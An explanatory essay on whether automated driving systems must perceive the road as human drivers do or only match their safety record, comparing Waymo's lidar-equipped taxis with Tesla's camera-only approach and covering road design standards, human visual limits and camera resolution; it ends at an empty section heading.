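# Must self-driving cars perceive the road as people do, or only drive as safely?

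## What would it mean for a car to perceive as a driver does?

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all of a vehicle's driving, without human supervision, under stated conditions such as certain streets, speeds and weather. Companies now use these systems to carry passengers in several American cities, on roads designed for people who drive by sight. Some people would require the systems to take in and use information much as a human driver does before allowing them on those roads. Others would accept any method of perception that leads to no more crashes and injuries than human drivers cause.

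In *Seeing Like a Sedan*, the historian Andrew Miller imagines two driverless taxis side by side in Austin, Texas, during an autumn downpour. One belongs to Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, and carries cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The other is a Tesla that senses the street with only eight cameras. Both companies were already carrying passengers in Austin when Miller wrote in late 2025, but he admits that he made up part of the scene, since Tesla's taxis there still had a safety monitor in the passenger seat.

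Someone waiting at the kerb could ask either company two questions, and a good answer to one would not answer the other. The first is how many people its cars have hurt, over how many miles, on streets like this one. The second is how the car will tell a cyclist from the reflection of a brake light.

### How a driving system works

A camera records colour, texture and lettering. It emits no light, so at night it depends on headlights and street lamps. It doesn't measure distance directly, so software has to estimate depth by comparing pictures from cameras set apart, or successive pictures as the car moves. Lidar emits its own light, so it works in the dark. It measures the position of surfaces in three dimensions, to the millimetre by Waymo's own account in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. Radar emits radio waves, and the echoes give the distance and speed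 of other vehicles at a coarser resolution. In the Austin rain, only the cameras on either car can detect that a traffic light is red. Raindrops can cover a lens and block laser pulses, but they barely affect radar.

Software then turns these signals into movement. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical arrangement as a chain of separate modules. A localisation module works out where the car is by matching the sensor data to a stored map. If a cyclist wobbles out from the kerb, a perception module detects her, classifies her and estimates her position and speed. A prediction module forecasts her path, and everyone else's, over the next several seconds. A planning module chooses the car's path, and a control module converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands.

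Engineers like this arrangement because they can trace a fault to one module and repair it there. But a perception module typically passes on a box and a label for each object and drops the rest of the scene, as Kapse (2026) points out in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*. The cyclist's glance over her shoulder, which would warn many drivers that she is about to turn, may never reach the planner. Errors can also carry forward, so that one misread traffic light affects every later step.

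The alternative is an "end-to-end" design, in which a single neural network, a program that learns from examples, converts images into steering. An early example is ALVINN, a 1989 system. Its network took in a camera image of 30 by 32 units and a laser range image of 8 by 32, passed them through 29 intermediate units, and output how sharply to turn. Because a single network can use both kinds of sensor, the choice between modules and a single network is separate from the choice between cameras and lidar, although the rivalry between Tesla and Waymo tends to make them look like one.

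The two designs have also grown closer. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, observe that many systems called end-to-end keep internal maps of the scene, lists of objects or forecasts of traffic. They count as end-to-end because their developers train all these parts together to improve the final driving plan. Tesla's design is near the end-to-end extreme. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that since version 12 of its software, released in 2024, one network has turned camera images into driving commands. Waymo also relies on large networks, but adds a separate layer that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law.

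Claims about machine perception must also account for who is driving, because a supervised car's results come from both the machine and the person watching the road. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, sorts vehicle features into levels from 0 to 5 and reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5, at which the system performs the complete driving task. Driver assistance falls below Level 3. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can steer, brake and handle junctions for a whole trip, but it is driver assistance because the person behind the wheel must watch the road and be ready to take over. A person who stops watching is still the driver. In a chart in SAE Update (2022), SAE tells users of such features that they are driving even with their feet off the pedals.

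### Five levels of human likeness

A car can resemble a human driver in its sensors, internal processing, errors, visible behaviour or outcomes. People who ask for a "human-like" car seldom want all five, and they often don't say which they want.

Sensors are the easiest level to inspect. The Tesla in the rain works from light, as the driver in the next lane mostly does, while the Waymo adds two senses that no driver has. But even the Tesla resembles a driver only loosely. Firestone (2020) notes in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that human sight is sharp and coloured at the centre of gaze but blurry and nearly colour-blind towards the edge, whereas a digital image may be equally sharp all over. Eight cameras can also cover every side at once, while a driver has to turn her head to look behind her.

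Internal processing is what happens to the information after it arrives. A human driver attends to some parts of the scene and neglects others. A network may rely on cues that no driver would use, a fault that researchers call causal confusion. In an example from *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a network associates stopped vehicles with red traffic lights in the background instead of with the vehicles themselves. Such a network might brake correctly behind vans queuing at a red light but fail to brake behind one that has stalled at a green light. The same work describes a remedy from Xia and colleagues, who made the processing more like a driver's by predicting where a human driver would look and giving those parts of the image more weight.

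Errors are a separate level because two observers can be equally accurate and still miss different things. A person and a camera may make the same error, such as losing sight of a pedestrian when driving into a low sun. Firestone cites an error that people don't share, in which an image classifier labelled an overturned school bus on a wintry road as a snowplow. Vision scientists use "error consistency" to mean how much more often two observers err on the same cases than their accuracies alone would predict.

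A car can resemble a human driver in its visible behaviour on the street. In *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), a study of people who use Tesla's driver assistance, participants wanted the car to drive "like a human", meaning according to local custom. One of them found the most assertive setting more human because people "roll through stop signs all the time". A full stop is lawful, but a driver behind who doesn't expect it can hit the car. Behaving like a human driver may therefore include copying bad habits.

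Finally, outcomes are crashes and injuries. A system matches human drivers on outcomes if it injures as many people per million miles as they do on the same streets, regardless of how it works internally.

If a car matches a driver at one level, we can infer surprisingly little about whether it does at the next. A camera-only car shares the driver's main source of information, but its network could be relying on the traffic light in the background.

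*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) shows how equal or better results can mislead in the same way. The researchers made simple pictures of black lines on grey, each with one main outline, either closed or open, among distracting line segments. People picked out the closed outline about 88 per cent of the time, while a neural network trained on such pictures scored 99.95 per cent. The researchers then tested the network, without further training, on 15 altered sets of pictures. It coped with moderately sized curved outlines and with extra corners, but did little better than guessing when the thickness or colour of the lines changed, so its high score was not enough to show that it had grasped what a closed shape is. People did as well with white lines as with black.

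Funke and colleagues also trained a second network that could use only small patches of each picture, 33 pixels across, and so could not follow an outline around. It still reached close to 90 per cent accuracy, largely because it could identify open shapes from a loose line end on a short segment. High accuracy on the task therefore did not require following the outline. These results come from line drawings and cannot be used to estimate crash risk, but they show that a network that succeeds as often as people do may not be succeeding in the same way.

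The reverse inference also fails. Odd behaviour is a reason to investigate a car's perception, but it doesn't by itself show that the perception is at fault. Firestone borrows from linguistics and developmental psychology the distinction between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does when prompted to act. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at objects that float without support. Poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew. Similarly, a car that hesitates oddly at a junction may have detected everything a driver would but have a poor rule for when to go.

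Developers sometimes give up human likeness in one respect for a gain in another. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (Janssen, Braat and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner based on the psychological theory that people think in two ways, one fast and intuitive, the other slow and deliberate. A neural network handles routine driving, and a second planner, which reasons from explicit traffic rules, takes over when the network's proposed path looks too risky. In simulated tests where other vehicles, some of them emergency vehicles, ran a red light, collisions fell by 89 per cent compared with the network alone, though the simulator supplied some perfect information that would not be available on a real street. The design resembles human thought in outline, but it uses lidar, and the researchers say it may drive less like a human once the deliberate planner takes over, which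 they accept for the sake of safety.

Training methods show the same trade-off. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common two-stage method. In the first stage, the network learns to drive like a person by copying recordings of competent human driving, which yields natural lane positions and smooth merging but also human biases. In the second, developers reward the network for wide safety margins and few interventions, not for resembling a human driver, and this can push it away from what a person would have done.

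### Trust, and what could warrant it

Passengers may trust a car more or less than it deserves. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trust as an attitude of the person who accepts a risk, and trustworthiness as the system's capacity to keep to a particular "contract". For the taxi in Austin, the contract might be to carry people across town in the rain at no more risk than a competent driver would pose. The paper calls trust warranted when trustworthiness causes it, which can be tested by supposing that engineers secretly degraded the car's detection of pedestrians. If a passenger's confidence could never register the change, because it rested on the smooth ride and the display, then it was unwarranted all along, even if the car had been safe. Too much trust leads people to over-rely on a system, and too little leads them to leave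 a good one unused.

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish trust warranted by a system's observable reasoning from trust warranted by its behaviour under evaluation. They compare the first to trusting a doctor who cites respectable studies, and the second to trusting a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. The dispute about driving follows the same division fairly closely.

The outcome view bases trust in a driving system on its results, chiefly its crash and injury rates compared with those of human drivers. The case for this view is strong because people fear injuries from cars and can count them. Examiners already license new drivers after watching them drive, without a theory of how their brains detect pedestrians. Human perception is also a doubtful ideal. Andrew Miller thinks it perverse to hold machines to the limits of human sight when they could do better. But the evaluation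 must deserve trust too. Jacovi and colleagues require its cases to match those the system will face later, and new situations keep arising on the road.

On the process view, trust also requires the system to pick up and use information in a way relevantly like a human driver. Supporters of this view point to those new cases. Janssen and colleagues warn that a network may apply a learned pattern to an unfamiliar scene because of features unrelated to the scene's meaning, and be confidently wrong. A driver who has never seen a mattress in the road still knows roughly what a mattress is. *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Time-Varying Traffic Flow* (2025) goes further, calling for a range of human perceptual and cognitive abilities and a feel for social convention, partly so that other road users can predict the car. The difficulty for this view is deciding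 which similarities are relevant, since some features of human perception keep people safe and others merely result from having two eyes and a brain that tires.

Few people hold only one of these views. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) summarises Lee and See's account of trust in automation, which lists a system's performance, process and purpose as grounds for trust. Waymo appeals to its safety data and also insists that nobody can build trust with a "black box". This asks for less than the process view does, because Waymo wants a process that engineers can check, and they can check it against physics and traffic law even if it doesn't resemble how a driver thinks.

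Experts often miss this choice because they work at different levels. Engineers mostly argue about sensors. Waymo puts the need for several kinds of sensor first among its ten lessons, and Tesla has answered for years that people drive without lidar. Cognitive scientists mostly argue about processing. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, reviewed a large body of experiments and judged deep networks "promising—but not yet adequate" as models of how people recognise objects. They were judging networks as theories of human vision, and a network could fail as a theory and still drive well. Firestone says that human-like processing is a separate question from the engineering goal of building a capable machine. The engineers' argument doesn't answer the scientists' question either. If camera-only taxis equalled Waymo's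 record, we would know that cameras can supply enough information to drive on those streets, but not whether the network used it as a driver does.

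## What do roads assume about human sight and attention?

Highway engineers use measurements of people to decide how far ahead a driver can see round a bend, how tall the letters on a sign are and how bright a lane line is at night. The street outside the taxi in Austin therefore reflects their assumptions about human drivers. A supporter of the process view could argue that only humanlike perception will suit such a street, but that depends on what the engineers assumed and whether a machine can meet those assumptions another way.

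### Room to stop

A driver coming over a hill needs to see far enough ahead to stop for whatever is lying in the lane. Engineers call this length the stopping sight distance, and the US Federal Highway Administration, or FHWA, wants it along the whole of every road and street. The formula comes from the design guide of AASHTO, the association of American state highway officials. In metric units it is:

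d = 0.278Vt + 0.039V²/a

V is the speed in kilometres per hour, t is the time in seconds between the hazard appearing and the driver pressing the brake, a is the deceleration in metres per second squared, and d is the distance in metres. The first term is the distance the car travels while the driver reacts (0.278 converts kilometres per hour into metres per second), and the second is the braking distance. AASHTO uses a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and a deceleration of 3.4 metres per second squared. FHWA's *Elements of Design* summarises the revision that introduced the deceleration figure.

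At 100 km/h the driver covers 69.5 metres before braking and 114.7 while braking, or about 184 in all. Reaction makes up a larger share of the stopping distance at town speeds. The Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT) uses the same 2.5 seconds in *Sight Distance*. In its table, reaction accounts for 110 of the 197 feet needed to stop at 30 mph, and 257 of the 728 needed at 70 mph.

AASHTO's 2.5 seconds is the reaction time of a slow driver. Savolainen, Donnell and Rosenow (2025), in *Speed and Sight Criteria for Geometric Design*, collected four decades of reaction studies. In one from 1982, 1,644 drivers who did not know they were being watched took 1.21 seconds on average to respond to an unexpected signal, and one in twenty took 2.40 seconds or longer. Young drivers on a test track reacted much faster to an object they expected (0.72 seconds) than to one that surprised them (1.10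 seconds). Savolainen and colleagues also analysed crashes and near-crashes from a study of more than 3,400 people's everyday driving. The mean reaction time was 1.3 seconds and the 90th percentile was 2.2, and they recommended that AASHTO lower its figure to 2.2.

Suppose an automated driving system brakes half a second after a hazard comes into view. By the formula, the car needs 13.9 metres plus 114.7, or about 129 metres, to stop. That is about 55 metres less than the guide allows for a human driver, so on a road built to the standard the car could stop with room to spare. But the half second is an assumption, and the comparison overstates the system's advantage over a typical driver because the guide deliberately assumes a slow one. A driver with the average reaction time of 1.3 seconds needs 151 metres, only 22 more than the automated system.

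The formula also assumes that the driver will recognise the hazard. A car at 100 km/h covers 28 metres every second, so software that needs two extra seconds to decide whether a dark patch is a tyre or a shadow loses all of the 55 metres that a quick reaction saves. Hard braking can save about as much distance as a quick reaction. In one test that Savolainen and colleagues list, surprised drivers braked at about 6 metres per second squared on a dry track, which would shorten the braking distance from 115 metres to about 65.

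Engineers must also assume a height for the driver's eyes, because it affects how much of the road a hilltop hides. They currently assume that the eyes are 3.5 feet above the road and that the object ahead is 2 feet high. On a long, evenly curved crest, sight distance is proportional to the sum of the square roots of the two heights, so a sensor 6 feet up on a taxi's roof could detect the same object from about 18 per cent farther away.

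It is harder to say how much this visibility improves safety. Savolainen and colleagues found 0.43 crashes per million vehicle miles on the freeway segments with the shortest sight distance, 495 feet or less, and 0.25 where drivers could see 1,010 feet. On other roads, shorter sight distances did not always mean higher crash rates. The rate peaked at 2.54 where sight distance was about 250 feet, but was only 0.85 at 155 feet or less, a figure based on just eight crashes. People may drive more slowly where they can't see far, so crash rates would reflect their caution as well as the road's geometry.

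### Signs for a quick glance

The Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD) is the national rulebook for signs, signals and markings. FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023) recommends at least one inch of letter height for every 30 feet of reading distance. By that ratio, six-inch letters are legible from 180 feet, which gives a driver at 40 mph about three seconds to read them. On faster single-lane roads, the recommended minimum for place names is eight inches, which also gives about three seconds at 55 mph.

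FHWA notes that a driver can take in a guide sign at a brief glance in good conditions, but the distance that gives three seconds to read a place name must also allow for inattention, bad weather, poor eyesight and lorries in the way. A letter at the limit of the rule fills about a sixth of a degree of the driver's view, nearly twice the size of the smallest letter readable with standard 20/20 sight. A camera that spread 1,920 pixels over a 50-degree view would cover the same letter with about six of them, so signs sized to allow for weak eyesight can still be hard to read with a wide-angle camera.

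Signs depend on retroreflection to be visible at night. A retroreflective surface sends light back towards its source instead of scattering it, so the sign looks bright to a driver, whose eyes are close to the line of the headlights. FHWA requires the lettering and borders of guide signs to be retroreflective. It also gave highway agencies until 6 September 2026 to adopt a method for keeping lane lines reflective enough. Retroreflection also helps forward-facing cameras, since they too sit close to the line of the headlights.

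Sign designers also repeat the message in several forms. A stop sign is red, carries the word STOP, and is the only sign that may be an octagon. FHWA advises against mounting another sign on its back where it would hide the outline. Drivers can therefore recognise a stop sign by its shape when snow covers the face, or from behind when it faces the cross street. Colour-blind drivers can rely on the shape and the word. A lidar that can't detect red could still, in principle, measure the sign's eight-sided shape.

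Drivers also read signs faster when they know what to expect. FHWA asks for uniform devices partly because uniformity shortens "perception/reaction time", and it wants most signs on the right-hand side of the road, where people look for them. The psychologists Jan Theeuwes and Hans Godthelp extended the idea to the whole street in *Self-Explaining Roads* (1995). They argue that a good road gets people to drive safely by its design alone. Drivers sort roads into types, such as motorway or residential street, and expect certain speeds and road users on each. If all residential streets look alike and none looks like a motorway, a driver will slow down and watch for children before reading any signs.

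A self-driving car can get some of this from a map, which may store the speed limit and road type. It still has to learn that a narrow street with parked cars and front gardens is a likely place for a ball to roll out.

### How drivers steer and brake

In 1938 the psychologist James Gibson and the engineer Laurence Crooks described driving in terms of space rather than signs. Scientific American's *Self-Driving Cars and Humans Face Inevitable Collisions* explains that in their theory, a driver's "minimum stopping zone" is the distance she would need to stop after slamming on the brakes. Her "field of safe travel" is the area ahead that she perceives as free of hazards. This field stretches along the lane like a tongue, narrows between parked cars, and shrinks suddenly when a van pulls out. The driver steers to keep the car in the middle of the field and brakes to keep the stopping zone inside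 it.

A driver can't measure either one with a ruler. David Lee (1976), in *A Theory of Visual Control of Braking Based on Information about Time-to-Collision*, showed how she could brake in time without knowing any distance or speed. A car ahead fills a certain angle of her view, θ, and as she closes in, the angle grows. Lee's quantity, called tau, is the angle divided by its rate of growth:

τ = θ / (dθ/dt)

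If a driver is at distance D from a car of width W and approaching it at speed v, the car fills an angle θ of roughly W/D in her view, and θ grows at a rate of roughly Wv/D². Dividing θ by its growth rate cancels the width and leaves D/v, the time to contact at the present speed. For a car 1.8 metres wide, 40 metres away and approached at 10 metres a second, θ is 0.045 radians and grows by 0.01125 radians a second. The ratio is 4 seconds, the time it takes to cover 40 metres at that speed.

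The rate at which tau changes then shows whether she is braking hard enough. With a steady deceleration a, tau changes at a rate of −1 + aD/v². To stop exactly at the bumper, she needs a = v²/2D, which makes that rate −0.5. So her present braking is enough as long as tau falls by no more than half a second every second.

Lee had shown that the image contains the information, but not that drivers rely on it alone. In later experiments, Patricia DeLucia found that people often expected a large, distant object to arrive before a small, near one that would in fact arrive first. Size would have made no difference if they had been relying only on tau.

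### Where human perception lets drivers down

Tau is of little use to drivers when a vehicle's image grows too slowly to notice. Hoffmann and Mortimer (1996), in *Scaling of Relative Velocity Between Vehicles*, put the slowest growth that drivers can use at about 0.003 radians a second. Someone driving at 100 km/h towards a stationary car would reach that threshold about 129 metres away, but the design guide allows 184 metres for stopping. Brake lights and hazard lights help by warning drivers earlier. At the same closing speed, a motorcycle 0.8 metres wide would not reach the threshold until it was about 86 metres away. People also tend to expect a small vehicle to arrive later than it does. This may be one reason drivers pull out in front of motorcycles.

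Drivers can also look straight at something and miss it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness when the person's attention is elsewhere. In the best-known demonstration, from *Gorillas in Our Midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999), people counted basketball passes in a video, and about half failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Crash investigators call it a "looked-but-failed-to-see" crash when a driver checks a junction, pulls out and hits a vehicle that was in plain view.

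In *Allocating Attention to Detect Motorcycles*, Pammer, Sabadas and Lentern (2018) asked 56 adults to judge the safety of ordinary traffic scenes in photographs. The last photograph contained an unexpected vehicle, either a motorcycle or a taxi. Of those shown the motorcycle, 65 per cent missed it, compared with 31 per cent of those shown the taxi. The participants were looking at still pictures, not driving, so these figures aren't miss rates for real junctions. But the gap suggests that people notice what they expect to meet, the same habit that makes uniform signs work.

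Eyesight limits what drivers can recognise at night. Wood, Tyrrell and Carberry (2005), in *Limitations in Drivers' Ability to Recognize Pedestrians at Night*, had ten younger and ten older drivers drive round a closed circuit and respond when they recognised a pedestrian. With dipped headlights, glare and a pedestrian in black, the drivers recognised the pedestrian only 5 per cent of the time. When the pedestrian wore reflective strips placed to show the movement of the body, and there was no glare, they did so every time.

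Many provisions in road design manuals compensate for human weaknesses. Engineers add reflective lettering because people see badly in the dark, and extra sight distance because some drivers react slowly. A machine may have none of these weaknesses, but it will have others that engineers had no reason to compensate for during most of the history of road design.

### What a driving system has to pick up

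Some information on a road reaches a car only as light. Lidar can often detect a painted line by how strongly the paint reflects its pulses, but a car needs a camera or similar sensor to read colour, lettering and signal state, unless the highway agency provides the information another way. Some traffic signals can transmit their state to vehicles by radio. TxDOT's *TMUTCD 2025* (2025), the Texas edition of the sign manual, describes this as a supplement to recognising the signals.

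Kerbs, potholes and parked vans can be identified by their shape and position, which people infer from what they see but lidar can measure directly. Human sight is just one of several ways to detect them, and often not the most precise.

Other information on the road can be understood only with some knowledge of people. Scientific American describes a driver who wants to merge from a side street and catches the eye of someone on the main road, who agrees to let her in. A camera can record the look and the nod, but acting on them requires knowing that a nod can give permission and that a wave may be meant for a friend on the pavement.

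This sorting helps to test the claim that cars need human-like perception because roads are designed for human eyes. Andrej Karpathy, who formerly led Tesla's work on machine vision, has argued that roads are built for vision, which is a reasonable argument for colour and text. But his argument is about sensors and doesn't settle how the car should process what they record.

A driver and a self-driving car can estimate the time to contact, D/v, in different ways. The driver may get it from the growth of an object's image, while the car's radar measures distance and closing speed and its software divides one by the other. Either method is good enough if the car brakes in time. Similarly, one system could recognise a stop sign by reading the word, another by its outline, and a third could have its position stored in a map. The reflective strips in the night experiment are an unusually clear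 case of design for human processing, since they work because people quickly recognise a moving body from a few bright points. A lidar that has already measured the pedestrian's outline doesn't need the strips.

Road features that engineers provided for people can still matter to a self-driving car. According to Scientific American's essay, a stop sign "clearly exists for human drivers" because it gives them time to look around, while an automated vehicle can scan its surroundings in a fraction of a second and need not always stop. But a hedge that hides the cross street from a driver also hides it from a camera and a lidar. The sign also settles who goes first, and the essay acknowledges that a car rolling through it would alarm the people nearby.

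The process view is stronger for real roads than for roads as the manuals describe them. People infer where a worn lane line runs from the kerb, the traffic and their memory of the last hundred metres. TxDOT warns that driving automation systems have "a limited ability to interpolate across gaps" in markings and signs, and it lists flaggers and temporary signs among the things they have difficulty with. FHWA allows state and local agencies to put new messages on signs without first running an experiment, and concedes that road users may find some of them unclear. A system that could only match signs against a fixed catalogue would have no entry for a new message.

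In cases like these, the car needs not only a good sensor but some grasp of language, and some idea of what roadworks are and why a person in an orange vest is holding up a hand. That supports the part of the process view that demands understanding, because a car without it would be unreliable however sharp its cameras were. But a machine might come to understand these things in a way that has little in common with how a human driver does.

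### Roads that allow for machines

Highway agencies have begun to treat machines as road users. The 11th edition of the sign manual lists "driving automation systems", which include both driver assistance and automated driving systems, among the operators for whom agencies may intend their signs and markings. It also has a new part about automated vehicles, according to AASHTO Journal's *New Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices Issued*. A revision that took effect in March 2026 made only technical corrections, as FHWA explains in *National Standards for Traffic Control Devices* (2026).

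The Texas edition of that part is explicitly optional. It suggests lane and edge lines at least 6 inches wide, dotted lines across the mouths of entrance and exit ramps, and dark contrast markings on pale pavement. It also advises agencies to use raised pavement markers only in addition to paint, because a vision system may miss the line that a person readily sees in a row of markers. In roadworks, agencies should remove old markings promptly, because the scars they leave on the surface can lead a car into the wrong position.

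Some of the suggestions address problems that cameras have and people don't. An LED sign flickers too fast for people to notice, but a camera with a short exposure may capture it at a moment when its lights are off, so TxDOT asks agencies to consider how often the lights refresh. Agencies may also add machine-readable codes to signs, provided the codes are invisible to people and leave the sign as readable as before. A car that could see only what people see would be unable to read these codes.

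Mostly, though, TxDOT expects clear, uniform and well-maintained signs and markings to help both people and machines. The evidence on lane lines supports this more for maintenance than for width. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025) found that faded lines, low contrast between line and pavement, and sharp curves were the main individual causes of failure in systems that steer to stay in lane, and that some combinations made failure much more likely. People also struggle with faded lines, but they have more other information to guide them.

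In *Pavement Markings to Support Automated Vehicles* (2025), the Minnesota Department of Transportation (MnDOT) compared line patterns. Longer stripes with shorter gaps improved detection at night, as did a black stripe after each white one. But the tests with four vehicle systems gave no evidence that line width, stripe length or contrast affected performance. Poor-quality lines caused some loss of tracking, and where a turn lane or ramp lacked a dotted line across its entrance, the vehicles often drifted into it. The null result for width is limited because the systems showed only whether they were tracking the lane, so the tests could not have detected whether a wider line gave them a larger margin before they failed.

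Evidence that wider lines help people is somewhat better, though still mixed. According to FHWA's summary of the research, studies from the 1980s and early 1990s were inconclusive about visibility, and later ones were more consistent. A 1995 study found that young drivers detected 8-inch lines from farther away than 4-inch lines on a left-hand curve. In MnDOT's *Examining Driver Preferences for Lane Line Patterns and Widths* (2025), 56 licensed drivers tried 11 stretches of road, and most preferred lines 6 inches wide and 12.5 feet long. Minnesota then adopted longer and wider lane lines from the start of 2026, with added contrast on concrete roads, according to the trade association ATSSA's *MnDOT study examines driver preferences for pavement markings*. A study of human drivers thus supported Minnesota's move to 6-inch lines, the same width the Texas manual suggests for machines.

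The vehicle tests are also limited because they covered lane-keeping systems, which assist a human driver and depend heavily on visible paint. An automated taxi that matches lidar data to a stored map could stay in its lane where the lines have worn away, as long as the lane has not moved since the company mapped it.

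## Does the fact that people drive by eye show that cameras are enough?

Tesla's case for leaving out lidar starts from the fact that people drive without it. At the company's Autonomy Day in April 2019, Karpathy told the audience that they had driven there using vision and their own neural networks. "You were not shooting lasers out of your eyes", he said, as Miller recounts. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called lidar "a fool's errand" at the same event. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, made the case again at a conference in January 2026. The financial website Finviz quotes him as saying that self-driving "is not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem".

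Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People drive by sight, without any sensor that measures distance directly.
2. Engineers design roads, signs and signals for people who see, so light carries the information that driving requires.
3. Cameras record that information, and a neural network can extract from it what a driver's brain does.
4. Therefore cameras and a neural network are enough.

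Musk stated the second premise in 2021, when he wrote that the road system "is designed for biological neural nets with optical imagers". Gizmodo (2021) called the remark correct but painfully obvious. Elluswamy contributes mostly to the third premise.

Musk and his engineers point to human drivers as evidence that driving is possible with light alone. They are not defending the process view, because their argument requires a car to resemble people only in its sensors.

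Musk also claims that lidar and radar make a car more dangerous. This claim needs a separate argument, because cameras could be enough even if adding lidar made a car safer.

### What the human example proves

The first premise is nearly right. Miller objects that drivers also hear sirens and screeching tyres, and feel when the tyres lose grip. Tesla can easily answer this objection, because microphones and motion sensors are cheap and using them doesn't require lidar. In his talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Elluswamy lists audio, speed, steering and navigation instructions among the network's inputs, alongside video from eight cameras.

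The third premise is much harder to establish. A human driver shows that light carries enough information for an eye and a brain working together, but not that a particular car's computer can do the brain's part of the work. For example, Elluswamy said in January 2026 that all of Tesla's vehicles had the sensors and computing power for autonomous driving. In April, Musk admitted that cars with the company's older computer, Hardware 3, would never drive unsupervised, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026). He later blamed the chip's memory, which can move data only about one-eighth as fast as its successor's.

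History also gives Tesla some support. In 1995 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns sent a car 1,600 kilometres on open roads using video cameras to see, and it drove itself 95 per cent of the way. Its cameras recorded only in black and white, and its computer needed several frames to locate a vehicle that had suddenly cut in. Miller takes this as a sign that cameras of that era needed help from other sensors. But he also says computing power was Dickmanns's main bottleneck, and computers have improved enormously since.

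Tesla can now cite its own driverless cars as evidence, as well as human drivers. Elluswamy said that the company's Austin taxis had begun carrying passengers without a safety monitor that January. On 3 September 2026 Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service there, according to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. So a camera-only system can drive a car through a city with nobody at the wheel, but judging how safely it does so requires crash records.

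Elluswamy acknowledges that the network's task is difficult. It must turn thirty seconds of video and other inputs, roughly two billion tokens (the small units into which software divides data), into two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration. With so much data, it can easily learn to respond to a coincidence instead of the real reason to brake. His solution is to train it on more examples of rare events. He says Tesla's customers can supply 500 years of driving a day, and the company keeps only the unusual parts. In one clip he showed, a car ahead began to skid, and the Tesla braked before that car had hit the barrier. He chose the clip, so it isn't evidence of how often the software reacts this early.

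Lidar can make up for part of what a network lacks. If a wardrobe falls off a van, a camera-only car has to infer from the image that the brown shape is solid and in its lane. Lidar pulses bounce off the wardrobe whether or not the network's training data included one on a road. Karpathy called lidar "a crutch" because he thought it gave developers a false sense of progress. He may be right about developers, but passengers are still safer with lidar for as long as the network needs it.

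### Comparing the eye with the camera

John Krafcik, a former chief executive of Waymo, rejects the third premise. He says that human vision is far more capable than Tesla's cameras and that Tesla's system has a "bad case of myopia", as Electrek (2026) reports. Whether he is right depends on the lens, the light and what the car needs to detect.

Whether a camera sees as sharply as a person depends partly on how wide its view is. Elluswamy says each camera has 5 megapixels, which makes the picture about 2,740 pixels across if it is one and a half times as wide as it is high. A person with 20/20 sight can separate details a sixtieth of a degree apart, so a camera needs at least 60 pixels per degree to match that. Spread over a 50-degree view, 2,740 pixels give 55 per degree, which is close. Spread over 120 degrees, they give only 23, and a pedestrian half a metre wide and 150 metres away would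 be about four pixels across.

Tesla's answer is to fit its current cars with three forward-facing cameras with different focal lengths, Miller writes, and the company estimates that they can detect vehicles about 250 metres ahead on highways. At that distance a car 1.8 metres wide would cover about 23 pixels of the 50-degree picture. A human driver would have to be looking in the right direction to see it. Detection at 250 metres would leave a margin of 66 metres over the 184 metres that American road designers allow for stopping from 100 km/h.

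Distance is a weakness of cameras. Two cameras side by side record an object at slightly different positions in their pictures, and software converts the shift into a distance. The error in that distance is roughly:

ΔZ = Z²Δd / (fB)

Z is the true distance, Δd is the error in measuring the shift, f is the focal length in pixels and B is the gap between the cameras. For the 50-degree camera, f is about 2,940. With an assumed gap of 20 centimetres and an error of half a pixel, the estimated distance is off by about 2 metres at 50 metres and about 19 metres at 150, because the error grows with the square of the distance.

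But a driver's eyes are only about 6 centimetres apart, so she can't judge long distances that way either. Lee showed that she can time her braking from how fast an object's image grows. A camera system can do the same, and may even do it better. At 100 km/h, the image of a stationary car 184 metres ahead grows at only about half the slowest rate that drivers can use. In the 50-degree picture it would widen by four to five pixels a second, which software could measure if the image were clean. Miller describes a case where this takes too long, when a car comes over a crest and there is a stopped vehicle ahead. Lidar measures the distance at once, while a camera-only system needs a little time to estimate it.

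At night the eye switches from cone cells, which register colour, to rod cells, which work in dim light. Miller says that cameras can't match the eye in these conditions, though he gives no measurements. But people also see poorly at night, as Wood and colleagues found when they tested drivers with pedestrians dressed in black. A camera might do better or worse than those drivers, but a lidar would not need the pedestrian's clothes to reflect headlights.

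The remaining difference is dynamic range, the ratio between the brightest and the darkest detail that a sensor can record in one view. A sensor needs a wide dynamic range to record a pedestrian in front of a low sun. A driver can squint, lower the visor or move her head, but the cameras are fixed to the car. Tesla said in April 2025 that its breakthrough, "direct photon counting", removed the effect of glare on its cameras. But once a pixel has reached its highest reading, no processing can recover the detail lost to glare. Better processing helps only where the sensor recorded the detail and the software then discarded it.

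### As safe as a driver, or much safer

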